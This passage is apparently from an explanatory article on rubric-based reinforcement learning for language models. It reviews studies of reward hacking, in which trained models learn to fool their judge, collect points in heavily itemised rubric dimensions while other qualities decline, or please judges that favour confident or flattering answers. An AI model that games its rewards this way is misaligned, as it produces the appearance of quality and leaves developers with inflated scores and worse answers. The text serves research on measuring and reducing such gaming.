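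The judges in both studies were language models, which may be biased, for example toward short answers. Doctors or patients might have been less critical of the trained models. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a judge from the same family as the one used in training found less damage than the other judges did. Developers who check a model with a judge similar to the one used to train it will therefore tend to underestimate the damage.

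A better judge solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes. Sometimes the judge used in training accepts an item that stronger judges reject, and sometimes the rubric leaves out things that matter. A stronger training judge makes the first less common. The figures of 85.8% and 78.4% come from a run that already had a strong judge, so most of that conflict probably comes from the second. The omitted-attribute theorem describes this situation, and here the resource that the omitted attributes would need is the reader's patience.

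*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. To measure gaming, it counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from a different model family does not. This count can show that a model has learned to fool its judge, but not that the rubric lacks a criterion, because both judges use the same list. Dropping criteria at random doesn't add missing ones either. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins.

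### Total scores that hide a decline

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, grouped rubric items into dimensions of quality and tracked each dimension's score during training. Some dimensions steadily got worse as the total score rose. One reason was that rubrics have more items for some dimensions than for others, and the model favoured the dimensions with the most items. People who weight a value tree make a similar mistake when they give an objective more weight because it is described in more detail. In a rubric, this can happen without any mistake of judgement, because the extra items add points.

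Their remedy for the imbalance is to have the model's answers compete within each dimension separately, so an answer can't make up for being unclear by collecting more points in a dimension with a long list of items. In tests on chat, science and medicine, this reduced the gaming and made improvement more stable.

To cover dimensions that the rubric omits, Xia and colleagues also use overall judgements of which answer is better. Their program looks for qualities that affect those judgements but that no rubric item covers, and adds them to the reward. This did better than both training on a single reward and simply combining several rewards. The advantage over a single reward suggests that splitting quality into parts can help in training as well as in grading, provided that something accounts for the qualities the parts leave out.

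The added dimensions have the same problem as comfort on the Swiss trains. When a program infers a quality from overall judgements, that quality can reflect anything the named items fail to explain, including a judge's liking for confident or flattering answers. Before developers train on such a dimension, they need to examine answers that score high and low on it to work out what it measures.
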